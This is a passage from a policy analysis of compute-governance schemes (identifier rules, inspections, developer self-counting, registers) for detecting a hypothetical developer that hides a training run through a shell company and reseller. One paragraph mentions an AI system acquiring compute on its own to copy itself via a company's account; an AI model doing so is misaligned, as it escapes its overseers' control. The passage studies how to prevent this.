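The shell company behind account (d) can currently rent chips without mentioning Alder. Under the rule, it would have to name an end user. If it named itself, a prosecutor would only need to prove that the statement was false, not that the model was dangerous or that Alder meant to evade a threshold.

How much this deters depends on the penalty. New York has enacted one of the few existing penalties of this kind, for a register of large AI developers that opens on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a developer that fails to correct false information faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day. Over Alder's 90-day run, the penalty would total $90,000, against a compute bill of about $325 million, so a developer could treat it as a small operating expense.

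For a developer that cares only about money, the fine has to satisfy:

Fine > gain from hiding / chance of detection

Suppose hiding the run is worth $20 million to Alder. With all four links hidden, the chance of detection was 5.2%, so the fine would have to exceed $385 million to deter the company. Few legislatures would set a fine that high for a false form, but the FRONTIER Act comes close for a different offence. A company that defied an emergency order to suspend a model could owe up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

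Personal liability may work better than large fines, because the nominee and the lawyer who set up the shell gain far less than Alder does and have more to fear from a criminal charge. Employees who know the truth could also come forward if the law protected them. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the July bill for leaving out the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft.

A dishonest developer can also look respectable by buying a five-year-old consultancy with a current LEI, a tidy filing history and no connection to AI. SIIA expected customers to evade checks this way, using false identities or third parties to hide the real owner, and thought it would be easy. But it was writing mainly about hackers, who can do damage with a few rented servers and a stolen card. Alder's front company has to negotiate a $65 million contract, and its provider can ask why a consultancy with six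 employees needs 15,000 H100s. The owner would also have to report the purchase of the consultancy.

Providers might stop asking such questions once a customer had a valid LEI, and the rule would then make matters worse. Governments should state that having a customer's valid LEI is no defence for a provider that ignored obvious warning signs.

### How much detection would improve

An LEI issuer can only repeat what a company reports or what its home register records, so yearly renewal would not expose the nominee behind account (d). The best reply is that the rule also requires the identity of the end user, which no company register contains.

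The earlier estimates for Alder's links gave a 55% chance of detecting the run. If an honest reseller declared Alder as its customer, the probability of finding the link to account (e) might rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The chance of detection would then be 93%, with the other three links unchanged. If the reseller lied, the chance of detection would stay at 55%.

So the rule would help a lot if Alder's business partners were honest, but very little if all of them were part of the scheme. Resellers are more likely to be honest than shell companies, because most resellers have many customers and a business to lose, while a shell exists to hold one account.

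Industry groups doubt that providers could collect this information. In a joint letter published by the trade group CCIA (2024), several associations said that providers "do not readily have access" to details such as customers' AI training practices. The identifier rule is easier for providers to follow, because the customer makes the declaration and the provider only has to refuse service to customers who haven't made one. But the provider has no duty to check the declaration, so somebody else must check it.

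Besides helping with split runs, the rule might help prevent an AI system from acquiring more compute on its own, for instance to copy itself. For this reason, Egan and Heim suggest checking that whoever rents compute is a legitimate legal entity. An AI system cannot hold an LEI, but it might still use the account of a company that has one.

### A central list of developers

A file that showed who rents how many chips, and where, would interest competitors, investors and foreign intelligence services. A sudden jump in a developer's total would reveal that it had begun a large training run.

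Customers' names are the least secret part of the reports. New York will publish a list of the large developers that file with it, and LEI records are already public. The amounts and locations of compute need protection. The pooling body could store them separately from the names, or leave them in national files and search those files when it needs a total.

Giving the declaration to the provider could reveal a customer's compute use to a competitor. Ramzanali points out that the parent companies of the three biggest cloud providers supply, invest in and compete with their own cloud customers. A developer that used chips in Google's cloud through a reseller might have to tell Google, a rival, how much it was using. Customers should therefore send the declaration to their government and give the provider only a receipt number.

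In the United States, the scheme would probably need an act of Congress. SIIA, an industry lobby, argues that the Stored Communications Act bars providers from giving the government a customer's name, address and payment details without legal process, and that no agency rule can override a statute. SIIA has an interest in that reading, but if lawmakers want the scheme, they can simply pass a law that allows these disclosures.

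### Three alternatives

#### Identifiers with inspections

The pooling body could keep the identifier rule and ask national authorities to inspect, say, the twenty customers with the largest totals each year, plus a random sample of the rest. If each inspection cost $1 million, those twenty would cost less than 1% of SIIA's estimate for the 2024 proposal.

An inspector can look beyond the company's paperwork. The inspector would find a nominee, an empty office and no engineers at the shell company, and could read the contract with Alder at the reseller. A visit to Alder might expose both accounts at once, through its payments and the updates its machines exchange with other sites.

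Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of choosing Alder and a 90% chance of finding the whole run if they do. Inspections alone would then catch it 45% of the time. Adding them to the identifier checks raises the chance of detection from 55% to about 75%. If Alder has hidden all four links, the chance rises from 5% to 48%, so inspections add more when the identifier checks are likely to fail. A developer that kept every account small and out of its own name would be more likely to avoid a visit, which is why the random sample matters.

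The draft SAFE AI Act, described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would be more intrusive than an identifier requirement. It would put government evaluators inside American AI companies to test models before use. An evaluator working at Alder every day would be well placed to ask where a model was trained. The draft is not law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

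#### A duty on the developer to add up its own use

Some laws already place duties on compute customers that develop AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 bind only developers, whereas California's defunct SB 1047 would also have bound compute providers.

New York amended the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act counts all the compute used to train a model, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, no matter who rented the machines. It also defines a "person" to include a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert", so several companies that trained a model together could count as one developer. Alder would have to include accounts (d) and (e) in its total, and nobody would need to match records.

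Alder would also be the only one counting its compute. The transparency reports that the Act requires cover matters such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not how much compute the developer used or where. They are due when the developer releases the model, after the main training run is over. If Alder decided that its total was 9×10²⁵ FLOP, New York would have no second figure to compare it with.

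The definition of an affiliate can also be badly drafted. New York treats companies as affiliates when one controls the other "directly or indirectly". The July text of the FRONTIER Act mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a subsidiary the developer owns directly, like the one with account (b).

#### A register made for AI developers

New York's register is the first of this kind to become law. A large developer must file all the names under which it does business, its main address and its New York offices. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years. For a publicly traded developer, the threshold is 50%. The developer must renew the filing every two years, or sooner if something material changes.

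This finds owners that a register with a 25% ownership threshold would miss. If Alder were private, the filing would name its 10% shareholder. But the register only records a developer's owners, and Alder's hidden accounts are held through the shell and the reseller, which the form would not clearly require Alder to list. A register for compute reporting should record which companies buy compute for the developer, and give the developer a number that every provider has to quote.

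The thresholds leave gaps too. New York counts only developers that, with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year, so a rich laboratory with no product to sell would not have to file. The FRONTIER Act would create a public federal registry, but only for developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Alder's run costs about $325 million, so Alder might never appear in New York's filings or the federal registry.

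#### What each would do with accounts (d) and (e)

| Scheme | Account (d), the shell company | Account (e), the reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier rule alone | The shell gets a valid LEI and probably names itself as end user | The reseller names Alder, unless it lies |
| Identifiers with inspections | An inspector finds a company with no engineers | An inspector reads the reseller's contract with Alder |
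| Developer adds up its own use | Alder must count it, but nobody checks | Alder must count it, but nobody checks |
| Register of developers | Missing, unless the form asks who buys compute for Alder and Alder answers truthfully | The same |

The duty on the developer is the best legal foundation because it covers the whole run however Alder arranges its contracts. Regulators would need an independent record to check compliance, and providers' reports with declared end users could supply one. Inspections would deal with cases where both the developer and its partners lie. The identifier rule is worth having, mainly because it is cheap and would work well on honest firms, but a government that adopted it alone would learn little about dishonest ones.

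If negotiations forced governments to give up one of the four conditions, they could most easily drop the current LEI, because a home registration number serves nearly the same purpose. They should keep the declaration of the end user, since it is the only condition that could connect Alder to its reseller.
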